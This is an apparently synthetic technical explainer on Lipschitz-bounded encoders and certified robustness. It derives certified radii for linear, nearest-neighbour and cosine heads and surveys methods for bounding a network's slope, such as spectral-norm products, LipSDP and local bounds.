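# Lipschitz-bounded encoders and semantic robustness

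## What is the argument from a bounded encoder to robust meaning?

A Lipschitz-bounded encoder is the part of a machine-learning system that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers, with a proven limit on how much those numbers can change for a given change in the input. Engineers build such encoders mainly to defend against small, deliberately chosen input changes that make a system give a wrong answer. Because a small change to the input can change the numbers only a little, there is also a broader hope that two inputs with the same meaning will get nearly the same numbers, and therefore the same answer. That conclusion about meaning requires several premises besides the limit itself.

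### Encoders, heads and distances

Many classifiers and search engines have two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder maps an input x to a vector of activations E(x), called the representation of x. The head maps the representation to an answer. One kind of head is a linear classifier, which scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score. Another is a nearest-neighbour rule, which returns the stored item whose representation is closest to E(x). The margin is the difference between the scores of the top two answers.

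Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied a clear case of this split in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an encoder of about a billion parameters that had learned from some ten million YouTube images, and trained a car detector on its last layer without altering the encoder. When they changed pictures of cars by amounts that are hard to see, the detector no longer recognised the cars. They called such an input an adversarial example, meaning a correctly classified input plus a tiny change, found by a search, that makes the classification wrong.

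Whether a change counts as tiny depends on the chosen input distance, so every guarantee in this field holds relative to that choice. For images, the distance is usually Euclidean (ℓ2), the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. For text, it is often the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

Semantic robustness is a property of the whole system, encoder and head together. A system is semantically robust if its answer changes when the task-relevant meaning of the input changes, and stays the same when the input changes but that meaning does not. A sensitivity failure occurs when the answer changes but the meaning does not, as with the altered car pictures, and an invariance failure occurs when the meaning changes but the answer does not.

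### Lipschitz continuity

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs u and v,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖.

The double bars stand for length, so the left side is the output distance and the right side is L times the input distance. The smallest L for which the inequality holds for every pair of inputs is the Lipschitz constant, or the slope for short. It equals the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs. A Lipschitz bound is any number proved to be at least as large as this constant. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, gives this definition for Euclidean distance and a second version that measures distance differently for inputs and outputs.

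In one dimension, the slope is how steep the graph is. The function 3x has a slope of 3, and the absolute value |x| has a slope of 1, even though its graph has a kink at zero. The function x² has no finite slope over all numbers because it gets steeper without limit. It rises by 1 between 0 and 1, and by 201 between 100 and 101. On the interval from 0 to 5, its slope never exceeds 10, so 10 is its local Lipschitz constant there. A local constant covers only inputs in a stated region. The global constant covers all inputs, so it is never smaller than a local one.

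Ordinary continuity is weaker. It guarantees that the output change shrinks towards zero as the input change does, but not at any particular rate. For example, the square root of x is continuous between 0 and 1, but moving x from 0 to 0.0001 changes the square root by 0.01, which is 100 times the step. Moving x from 0 to 0.00000001 changes it by 10,000 times the step. No single L covers all such steps. A Lipschitz constant lets one calculate in advance the most the output could change for an input change of a given size.

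### From Fourier series to neural networks

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known slope, traces the inequality to an 1864 study of Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who used it again about a decade later to determine when a differential equation has a unique solution.

Szegedy's group applied it to adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, and succeeded on every sample they tried. One of their small networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, made no errors on its training images. Changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Noise shows how a network responds to a typical disturbance, whereas the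 slope measures its response to the worst one, and these responses can differ greatly.

To explain the instability, Szegedy and colleagues treated a network as a chain of operators, one per layer. If layer k stretches any change by at most a factor L_k, the whole chain stretches it by at most L_1 × L_2 × … × L_K. For the eight main layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, they computed factors of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of these factors is about 793,000, excluding the normalisation layers, which have their own factors. Without the last layer, which computes the class scores and serves as the head, it is about 198,000. With the full product as the bound, an input change of length 0.01 could shift the scores by nearly 8,000.

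They drew only a limited conclusion from these numbers, because a large bound is an upper limit and does not show that any input change comes near it. The bounds also do not explain another of their findings, that adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in a second network with a different design or different training data.

### The four premises

A small Lipschitz bound limits how much an encoder's output can change when its input changes slightly, so it seems to make the encoded meaning robust too. This argument has four premises.

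1. Slope: the representation moves at most L times the input distance.
2. Nearness: inputs with the same meaning lie within some distance ε of each other.
3. Reading: the head gives the same answer after any movement of the representation up to Lε.
4. Distinctness: inputs with different meanings have representations far enough apart for the head to tell them apart.

Take two inputs x and x′ with the same meaning. Slope and nearness together give

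‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ L · d(x, x′) ≤ Lε,

where d is the input distance. Write δ for Lε, and the result is the bounded-activation-change assumption: inputs with similar meaning have representations within a fixed distance δ of each other. With a slope of 2 and an ε of 0.1, for example, the two representations lie at most 0.2 apart. If the head gives one answer everywhere within 0.2 of E(x), then x and x′ receive the same answer.

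Slope, nearness and reading therefore rule out sensitivity failures but not invariance failures. An encoder that maps every input to the same vector is useless, yet it has a slope of zero and satisfies all three with any head. The argument also requires distinctness, which excludes such an encoder.

The slope premise also makes distinctness harder to satisfy. Suppose x and y differ in meaning and lie a distance η apart. The reading premise requires the head to give one answer throughout a ball of radius Lε around E(x) and a different answer throughout a ball of the same radius around E(y). The balls cannot overlap, so E(x) and E(y) must be more than 2Lε apart. But the slope premise allows them to be at most Lη apart, so Lη must exceed 2Lε, and therefore η must exceed 2ε. That is, inputs with different meanings must lie more than twice as far apart as inputs with the same meaning ever do.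 Lowering L cannot ensure this, because both distances are between inputs and depend on the task and the chosen input distance. An encoder may still behave better than its slope guarantees, but the slope does not explain that better behaviour.

### How the argument appears in the literature

Published versions of the argument are often shorter. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) states the expectation that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants are more robust against adversarial attacks, which does not involve meaning. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) does bring in meaning, presenting an upper bound on the slope as protection against "semantically meaningless perturbations in the pixel space". It then adds a lower bound, making the encoder bi-Lipschitz,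 so that it can neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The paper claims that this two-sided condition gives the representation a robust correspondence with the meaning of the input. The lower bound does help keep different inputs distinct, since it rules out an encoder that maps every input to the same point. But the two bounds preserve whatever input distance they are defined with, so if that distance does not already track meaning, they will not make the representation track it.

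Some authors assume the link to meaning outright. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, study a tool that re-expresses the activations of a language model as a short list of concepts a person can understand. They posit an ideal map from texts to concepts and assume that it is bi-Lipschitz in the number of edits:

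c₁ · (edits) ≤ (change in meaning) ≤ c₂ · (edits), with c₁ and c₂ both positive.

The left half implies nearness, because texts close in meaning can then differ by only a few edits. The right half implies that texts far apart in meaning differ by many edits. Li and colleagues offer the assumption as a practical stand-in, arguing that small changes to a text typically shift its meaning only slightly. Taken literally, the assumption is very strong, because no two different texts could have exactly the same meaning, and a paraphrase that replaced every word would count as a large change of meaning.

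*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026), which concerns ways to trace the behaviour of AI agents back to its source, starts one step later in the argument by assuming that the representation changes by a bounded amount. The scheme encodes an action and assigns it to the nearest of several fixed points, or centroids. If rewording the action moves its representation by less than half the difference between its distances to the nearest and second-nearest centroids, the assignment stays the same. The proof is sound and needs neither a slope nor an input distance, but the guarantee applies only if real rewordings move the representation that little.

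In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) measures distinctness, which others assume. A text passes his test if its representation moves further under edits that change its meaning than under edits that preserve it. On HotpotQA, a public set of questions with supporting passages, long paragraphs passed in 98 to 100% of cases and short adversarial queries in only 20 to 30%.

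### A published stability theorem

*Breaking the Regional Barrier* (2026) includes a full proof of the slope premise. It presents OmniAir, a system that forecasts air pollutant levels at 7,861 monitoring stations around the world. OmniAir's encoder converts a station's coordinates, elevation, climate zone and local surroundings into a vector called a "semantic identity". The system links each station to the five others whose vectors are closest to its own.

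The theorem covers a multilayer perceptron, a network that alternates multiplication by a weight matrix with a simple nonlinear function. For K layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_K, and for any two inputs x and y,

‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖ · ‖x − y‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The nonlinear function has a slope of at most 1, so it never increases a distance. The first matrix stretches a distance by at most ‖W₁‖, and each further layer multiplies the bound by the norm of its own matrix. This layer-by-layer proof applies the chain of operators from 2013 to a new encoder.

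The authors conclude from the theorem that station identities vary smoothly with physical attributes and remain bounded and well behaved, "irrespective of extreme parameter configurations". The inequality is correct, but it does not support the quoted phrase, because the bound is the product of the norms and grows without limit as the weights grow.

The theorem also applies only from the vector that enters the perceptron onward. Before that point, OmniAir passes the coordinates through sines and cosines of several frequencies f, and for a coordinate p, the function sin(2πfp) has a slope of up to 2πf. The encoder's output can therefore change much faster with a station's position on the map than the product of norms indicates. This step is meant to make neighbouring locations distinguishable. According to the paper, adjacent stations in complex terrain can have entirely different pollution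 patterns, while pollution at stations thousands of kilometres apart can rise and fall together. The nearness premise therefore fails for this task when the input distance is geographic, and any link between closeness and similar pollution has to come from the other attributes.

### Slope relative to margin

The theorem would also hold for an encoder with a slope in the hundreds of thousands. Brau and colleagues remark that being Lipschitz "is not a rare property". A linear layer's slope equals its spectral norm, which is finite whenever the weights are. The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a slope of 1. A chain of such layers has a slope no larger than the product of their slopes, so every finite multilayer perceptron with ReLU units has a finite slope. The main exception among standard components is self-attention, the mechanism at the core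 of language models. Luo notes that its slope is finite only on a bounded region of inputs.

Even a small Lipschitz constant means little by itself. If every activation of an encoder with a nearest-neighbour head is divided by 1,000, the constant falls by a factor of 1,000, but so does the distance from each representation to every stored item. The nearest item stays the same, so every answer is unchanged, including those on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small bounds guarantee the absence of adversarial examples, but "small" has to mean small compared with the margin. Certification methods make this comparison explicitly by dividing the margin by the constant to get a distance within which the answer cannot change.

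Koomullil illustrates the problem with a hypothetical search query in which swapping one word for a synonym moves the representation by 0.35, while the margin is 0.10. The measured mismatch in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* is larger. Rewordings of 2,128 real tools moved the representation by 0.43 on average, against an average half-gap of 0.059. The stability condition therefore fails by a factor of about seven, and the guarantee no longer applies. Even so, only about 12% of the assignments changed. At least 95% of the average movement was neither towards the rival centroid nor away from it, and a bound on distance alone does not account for direction.

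## What does a bound on the encoder's slope guarantee about the final decision?

For an encoder with a linear head, a Lipschitz bound guarantees that the answer stays the same within some distance of each input, and that distance is easy to calculate. It depends as much on the margin and the head's weights as on the encoder's slope. The guarantee covers only whether the answer changes, not whether it is correct, so a wrong answer can also have a large guaranteed distance.

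### Deriving the certified radius

Let L be a Lipschitz bound for the encoder E. The linear head gives answer i the score

s_i(x) = w_i · E(x) + b_i,

where w_i is a row of weights and b_i is a constant, the bias. Let i be the winning answer at x and j any rival. The gap between their scores is

g_ij(x) = s_i(x) − s_j(x) = (w_i − w_j) · E(x) + (b_i − b_j).

When the input moves from x to x′, the biases cancel, and the gap changes by (w_i − w_j) · (E(x′) − E(x)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of such a product to the product of the two lengths. Adding the slope bound gives

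|g_ij(x′) − g_ij(x)| ≤ ‖w_i − w_j‖ · ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖w_i − w_j‖ · ‖x′ − x‖.

The gap therefore has a slope of at most L · ‖w_i − w_j‖. Rival j cannot overtake i until the gap has fallen to zero, and that takes an input change of at least g_ij(x) / (L · ‖w_i − w_j‖). The smallest of these distances over all rivals is the certified radius:

R(x) = min over j ≠ i of g_ij(x) / (L · ‖w_i − w_j‖).

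This result appears in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018). Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but this does not affect the radius because it preserves the order of the scores. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses a more general form in which each gap has its own Lipschitz constant, so a tighter bound on that gap's slope can replace L · ‖w_i − w_j‖.

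Suppose L = 2 and E(x) = (0.6, 0.2), and the head has three answers, A, B and C, with weight rows (3, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 0) and no biases. The scores are 1.8, 0.8 and 1.2, so A wins and C is second. The gap between A and C is 0.6 and w_A − w_C has length 1, so C cannot overtake A within a distance of 0.6 / (2 × 1) = 0.3. The gap between A and B is larger, at 1.0, but w_A − w_B has length 5, so the distance for B is only 1.0 / (2 × 5) = 0.1. The certified radius is the smaller of the two distances, 0.1, which comes from B even though B is in third place.

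### Bounding the whole score function

Much of the literature uses a shorter formula, which treats encoder and head as one function from the input to the list of scores. If K is a Lipschitz bound for that whole function in Euclidean distance, then

R(x) = margin / (√2 · K).

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the winner's score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount, t. The list of scores then moves by √2 · t, but the gap shrinks by 2t, which is √2 times as much. Brau and colleagues also state the formula for other distances, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, derives such a radius from Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz. With the ℓ∞ distance (the largest single change) for both inputs and scores, the factor is 2 instead of √2.

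In the example with three answers, the weight matrix has a spectral norm of 4, so K = 2 × 4 = 8. With a margin of 0.6, the shorter formula gives a radius of about 0.053, roughly half the row-by-row radius. When K is the product of L and the spectral norm, the row-by-row radius is always at least as large as the shorter formula's, because ‖w_i − w_j‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm. The row-by-row formula also keeps the encoder's bound separate, so an engineer can attach a new head to the same encoder without recomputing L.

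A large margin gives little protection if the slope is also large. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56, a common type of image classifier, has a margin of 10.2 on that image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Since a margin can fall at a rate of at most √2 · K, the ResNet's K must be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 100. A second classifier, whose scores have a slope of at most 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24. By the formula, its margin must be about 0.34, one thirtieth of the ResNet's. The actual difference in robustness may be larger than these distances suggest, because 0.24 is only a proven minimum for the second classifier, while the ResNet's answer does change at about 0.07.

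Certified radii are often much smaller than the distance at which an answer changes. Part of this gap comes from the head. According to the derivation, the answer stays the same if the representation moves by less than the smallest value of g_ij(x) / ‖w_i − w_j‖. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, tested this condition directly, without a slope bound. They froze encoders that earlier researchers had trained to resist attacks, and trained linear heads for new tasks. With an encoder from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a head for CIFAR-10, 42.2% of test images kept their correct answer under attack, but only 13.4% met the condition. Every image that met it kept its answer. The condition is sufficient, but it is conservative because it assumes that the representation moves straight towards the rival class,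 and most movements do not.

In the same experiments, Nern and colleagues measured the average distance an attack could move the representation. For an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this distance was 1.27 on ImageNet and 15.7 on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to the same size. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16%. A proven global Lipschitz bound is useful because it holds for both sets of images, whereas the sensitivity measured on one did not carry over to the other.

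### Heads that compare distances or angles

The encoder's bound is useful with any head whose stability is known. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that if the head gives the same answer everywhere within ρ of the representation E(x), and the encoder has slope at most L, then the whole system gives the same answer everywhere within ρ/L of x. This follows because an input change of at most ρ/L moves the representation by at most L · ρ/L = ρ.

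For a nearest-neighbour head, ρ is (b − a)/2, where a is the distance from E(x) to the closest stored item with the winning answer and b is the distance to the closest item with any other answer. This is the half-gap from the watermarking scheme in the previous section. The gap is halved because moving E(x) by t can both raise a and lower b by t. Khan and colleagues use this head with stored prototypes, each representing a whole class. Their training penalises steepness only between sampled pairs of inputs, so L is a target rather than a proven bound, and they describe the resulting robustness as empirical.

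Many search engines and image–text models compare directions instead of distances. They divide each representation z by its length and score it by its cosine similarity to a stored unit vector a_j, which is z/‖z‖ · a_j. This normalisation has no finite Lipschitz bound near the origin. For t > 0, the vectors (t, 0) and (−t, 0) are 2t apart before normalisation and 2 apart after it, so their distance is multiplied by 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches zero.

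Away from the origin it does. Alonso and Martín (2026), in *Some results on the Dunkl–Williams constant*, review an inequality that for Euclidean length reads

‖x/‖x‖ − y/‖y‖‖ ≤ 2‖x − y‖ / (‖x‖ + ‖y‖).

If both vectors have length at least r, the denominator is at least 2r, so the slope of normalisation is at most 1/r. Two opposite vectors of length r reach this bound. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi, 2026) uses the looser constant 2/r for the same step. If an encoder has slope at most L, the encoder followed by normalisation has slope at most L/r wherever the encoder's output has length at least r. Scaling down the encoder's output does not improve this bound, because L and r shrink by the same factor.

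When the system only needs to know which stored vector has the highest cosine similarity, one can avoid the difficulty at the origin. Dividing z by its length changes all the scores by the same factor, so the winner is the same as for a linear head whose rows are the vectors a_j. The certified radius becomes

R(x) = min over j ≠ i of ‖E(x)‖ · (cosine gap) / (L · ‖a_i − a_j‖).

Suppose L = 1, the cosines are 0.9 and 0.7, and the two stored vectors lie 1 apart. The radius is 0.8 if the representation has length 4, but only 0.02 if it has length 0.1. An input can therefore have a high cosine similarity and almost no protection if its representation is short. Systems that compare the cosine with a fixed threshold, for example to decide whether two pictures match, cannot use this shortcut and must use the bound L/r.

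*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar radius for an image-similarity measure that decides which of two candidate pictures is closer to a third. The encoder has slope at most 1 and output of length 1, and the radius is the margin divided by the distance between the two candidates' representations. The general formula divides by 2, the largest possible distance between vectors of length 1, so its radius is never larger. The system abstains when the representation is shorter than 1 before normalisation, to keep the slope of the normalisation from exceeding 1.

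The inequality also limits how any head can score a given pair of representations. Suppose a head has slope at most H and scores one input at least m above its threshold and another at least m below it. *CANDOR* (2026), which studies fixed encoders of medical images, proves that the two representations must then be at least 2m/H apart. If both representations have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.98, they are 0.2 apart, so the margin m can be at most 0.1H. A head can still separate them, since any two distinct vectors are separable, but a margin above that limit requires a steeper head.

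### Rescaled encoders and constant encoders

The previous section showed that rescaling an encoder with a nearest-neighbour head changes its slope but not its answers. The radius formula shows that the same holds with a linear head if its weights are rescaled to match. Multiplying the encoder by a positive number c and dividing the head's weights by c changes L to cL and ‖w_i − w_j‖ to ‖w_i − w_j‖/c. This leaves their product unchanged, along with the scores and the certified radii. Choosing c = 1/L therefore gives any encoder with a finite, nonzero L a slope of at most 1 without making the system more robust.

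*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to whole classifiers. If a network's scores have slope K, dividing them all by K gives a network with slope 1 and the same accuracy, decision boundary and resistance to attack. Fixing the slope at 1 therefore only sets the scale of the scores. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) reaches a matching conclusion for encoders, because an encoder of slope L is equivalent to multiplying the input by L and then applying an encoder of slope 1. Engineers still fix the slope at 1 because, with a known slope, they can train the network to increase the margin and so the certified radius.

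Lowering the slope during training does not necessarily raise the radius, because the distances between representations tend to shrink too. Khan and colleagues make this point about their own method, in which the numerator and denominator of the radius both decrease as L decreases.

A constant encoder is the extreme case, with a slope of zero. The gap between the scores never changes, so the certified radius is infinite, but every input gets the same answer, which is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if their robustness training method requires an extremely large certified radius, constant functions become an optimal solution.

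### A limit that applies to every head

A slope bound gives a minimum level of robustness for one head. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, instead prove a minimum level of failure for every possible head on a given encoder.

Their measure is mutual information, written I(X; Z), which expresses how much the representation Z reveals about the input X. It is zero when the two are independent. The representation vulnerability of an encoder, RV, is the largest drop in mutual information that an adversary can cause by moving each input by at most ε. The adversarial risk is the probability that some point within ε of an input receives a label other than that input's correct one. For k equally common classes and any head,

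adversarial risk ≥ 1 − (I(X; Z) − RV + log 2) / log k.

The difference I(X; Z) − RV is the information that remains under the worst attack. If none remains and there are ten classes, the risk is at least 1 − 0.693/2.303, or about 70%, so no head can classify more than about 30% of inputs correctly under attack. With two classes, log k equals log 2, so the lower bound on the risk is never above zero and the theorem places no limit on the head.

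Multiplying the encoder by a nonzero constant leaves mutual information unchanged, which Zhu and colleagues cite as an advantage over measures that improve when the encoder is divided by a large number. A constant encoder has zero vulnerability but also zero mutual information, so by the theorem its risk with ten classes is still at least 70%.

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues estimated the limit on accuracy under attack for several trained networks, using the class scores as the representation. The limit was about 30% for ordinary networks, whose measured accuracy under attack was close to zero. For networks trained to resist attacks, the limits were about 75% and the measured accuracy was about 50%. These limits are not proven. They would be too low if the neural network used to estimate the mutual information missed some of it, and too high if the search for the worst attack failed to find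 it.

They also tested whether a better head could compensate for an encoder that is vulnerable to attack. An encoder trained without labels to preserve as much information as possible, with an ordinary head, reached 58.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.2% under attack. Training the head to resist attacks raised accuracy under attack to 15.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 29.8%. When they trained the encoder to preserve information under attack, the same kind of head reached 52.3% on unaltered images and 31.5% under attack. Improving only the head therefore gave less than half the accuracy under attack that was reached with the better encoder.

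### Stable answers and correct answers

A certificate proves that the answer stays the same within the radius, but not that it is right, because the derivation uses only the classifier's scores, not the true label. If a classifier confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will also label every image within the radius as a dog. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true label when the classifier is used, which no current method has.

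Certified robust accuracy is the share of labelled test inputs for which the model's answer is correct and the certified radius is large enough. For a new input, the user learns the radius but not whether the answer is right.

A network can have valid certificates for answers that have nothing to do with what the images show. Béthune and colleagues gave the images of CIFAR-100 random labels and trained a network with slope at most 1 until it matched 99.96% of those labels. The formula still gives a positive certified radius whenever one of the network's scores is strictly ahead. The bound on the slope limits how fast the scores change between two images, but does not determine which images should share an answer.

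### An example with two coordinates

A small example shows the difference between slope and meaning. Each input is a pair (x1, x2), where x1 is either 0.1 or −0.1 and x2 is any value from −10 to 10. The input's meaning is the sign of x1, so x2 is irrelevant.

If an encoder has slope at most 1, the representations of two inputs can be no farther apart than the inputs themselves. The inputs (0.1, −10) and (0.1, 10) have the same meaning, but their representations can be up to 20 apart. The inputs (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, 5) have opposite meanings, but their representations must be within 0.2 of each other, a hundredth of the distance allowed for the first pair.

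The table compares four encoders. Both meanings are equally common, and x2 is spread evenly over its range, independently of x1. The head outputs "positive" if the representation is above zero and "negative" if it is below. It always outputs "positive" for the constant encoder.

| Encoder | Slope | Largest movement with the same meaning | Distance between (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, 5) after encoding | Accuracy | Certified radius |
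|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 100 · x1 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 0.1 |
| x2 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 5 on average |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | unlimited |

For the first encoder, let the two scores be z and −z, where z is the representation. At x1 = 0.1, the scores differ by 0.2 and the weights differ by 2, so the radius is 0.2 / (1 × 2) = 0.1. This is the exact distance to the point where the answer changes. For the encoder x2, the same calculation gives a radius of |x2|, which is 5 on average. Its certificates are typically fifty times larger than those of the correct encoder, although its answers are no more accurate than coin flips.

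The encoder 100 · x1 has the largest slope in the table and works perfectly, while x2 and 0 satisfy the slope bound but carry no information about meaning. The four premises from the previous section cannot all hold here for any value of L, because they would require inputs with different meanings to lie more than 40 apart, and some lie only 0.2 apart. The encoder x1 succeeds because it does not depend on x2. The slope bound does not favour x1 over x2, so the labels used in training have to.

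Certified robust accuracy ranks the right encoder first only at a suitable radius. At 0.1, the encoder x1 scores 100%, x2 scores 49.5% and the constant encoder scores 50%. At 0.15, x1 scores zero because none of its certificates extend to that radius, while x2 still scores about 49% and the constant encoder 50%, so an engineer choosing by this measure would pick the constant encoder. No system that answers every input correctly could do better than x1 at 0.15, since inputs with opposite meanings lie only 0.2 apart.

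## How can an encoder's slope be bounded, and how tight are the bounds?

An engineer can compute a Lipschitz bound for a trained network, or restrict the network during training so that its slope cannot exceed a chosen value. Bounds computed after training are often far larger than the actual slope, which makes the certified radii small. Bounds enforced during training are usually tighter, but they rule out some common components, especially the attention layers of language models. A certificate based on either kind of bound can be false if the code that computes the bound contains a mistake.

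### The product of layer norms

The bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet. It is loose because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one linear layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100. The true slope is 1, because the two layers together leave every input unchanged.

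The nonlinear functions between the layers loosen the bound further. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* corrects the constant used for the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's maximum slope is 1/4, but earlier work used 1. That value still gives a valid bound, but in a network with ten sigmoid layers the bound is about a million times larger than it would be with 1/4.

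ReLU's constant of 1 is exact, yet the product can still be loose. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, use the absolute value as an example. A network with two hidden units computes it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The hidden layer has weights 1 and −1, and the output layer has weights 1 and 1. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2. But only one of the two units is active at any nonzero x, so the slope is 1.

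### Exact computation and sampling

A ReLU network is linear across inputs that activate the same units, and its slope there is a single spectral norm. The exact Lipschitz constant is the largest of these norms over all the patterns of active units that inputs can produce. A network with 100 hidden units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it for every network in polynomial time. The exact methods listed in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), such as mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound search, take exponential time.

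A much faster approach is to compute the derivative at many inputs and keep the largest value. This gives only a lower bound, because the steepest place may lie between the samples. For example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 might have a slope of 100 on a stretch of length 0.001 and a slope of 1 everywhere else. A thousand random samples would all miss the steep stretch about 37% of the time, giving an estimate of 1. Using that estimate as L would make the certified radii 100 times too large.

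Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an earlier method based on sampled gradients does not guarantee an upper bound, and that Virmaux and Scaman's greedy algorithm can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. A lower bound is still useful alongside a proven upper bound, because the true constant lies between them.

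### Semidefinite programs

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed LipSDP, which bounds all the layers together. It starts from a fact about a single unit. If the input to a ReLU changes by u and its output changes by v, then v has the same sign as u (or is zero) and is no larger, so v(u − v) ≥ 0. LipSDP searches for non-negative weights λ, one per unit, and the smallest ρ for which

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2 Σ λ_i v_i(u_i − v_i)

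holds for all values of Δx and v. Here Δx is the change in the network's input and Δf the change in its output. In a real network the right side is never negative, so ‖Δf‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. Every term is quadratic, so the inequality amounts to a condition on the eigenvalues of one large matrix. Finding the smallest ρ is then a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem with a single best value that standard solvers can find.

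When the input x to the absolute-value network changes by d, the inputs to its two units change by d and −d. If the units' outputs change by v₁ and v₂, the network's output changes by v₁ + v₂. With ρ = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the left side minus the right side simplifies to (d − v₁ + v₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore gives a bound of 1, the exact slope, while the product gave 2.

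It is not always exact. The function

g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 elsewhere, but the best LipSDP bound is 2. The program contains the network's weights but not its biases, so its bound has to hold for every choice of biases. If both biases were 1 instead of −1, the two units would be active together between −1 and 1, and the slope there would be 2.

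LipSDP also takes far more computation than the product. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), it gives the tightest upper bounds of any method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but it scales much worse to deep and wide networks. Users can get a looser bound faster by letting the program adjust fewer weights λ. The number of weights can range from one per layer to roughly the square of the number of hidden units.

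The version with the most weights, which adds a constraint for every pair of units, turned out to be wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) describes a small network shaped like a cosine, with a slope of about 1, for which this version accepts an arbitrarily small bound. The pairwise constraint requires that the output changes of two units never differ by more than their input changes do. If the inputs of two ReLU units both rise by 1 but only one unit is active, the input changes are equal while the output changes differ by 1, so the constraint fails. Later work, such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), avoids the problem by dropping the pairwise constraints and keeping one weight per unit.

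### Local bounds

A certificate for one input needs a bound only near that input, where many units cannot switch between active and inactive. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, use this to tighten LipSDP. Their method takes a ball of inputs with a given centre and radius r, and works through the network one layer at a time:

1. It computes each unit's input at the centre of the ball.
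2. It bounds how fast that unit's input can change, using the layers already processed. If the bound is K, the unit's input stays within rK of its central value.
3. It finds the smallest and largest slope of the activation function on that interval. For a ReLU, both are 1 if the interval is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. If the interval contains zero, they are 0 and 1.
4. It solves a small semidefinite program with these slopes and passes the result to the next layer as a matrix.

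Both units of the function g above have negative inputs everywhere in a ball of radius 0.5 around zero, so the method gives a bound of 0, which is exact. Its running time grows linearly with the number of layers. It can bound any consecutive layers, so it can be applied to an encoder without its head.

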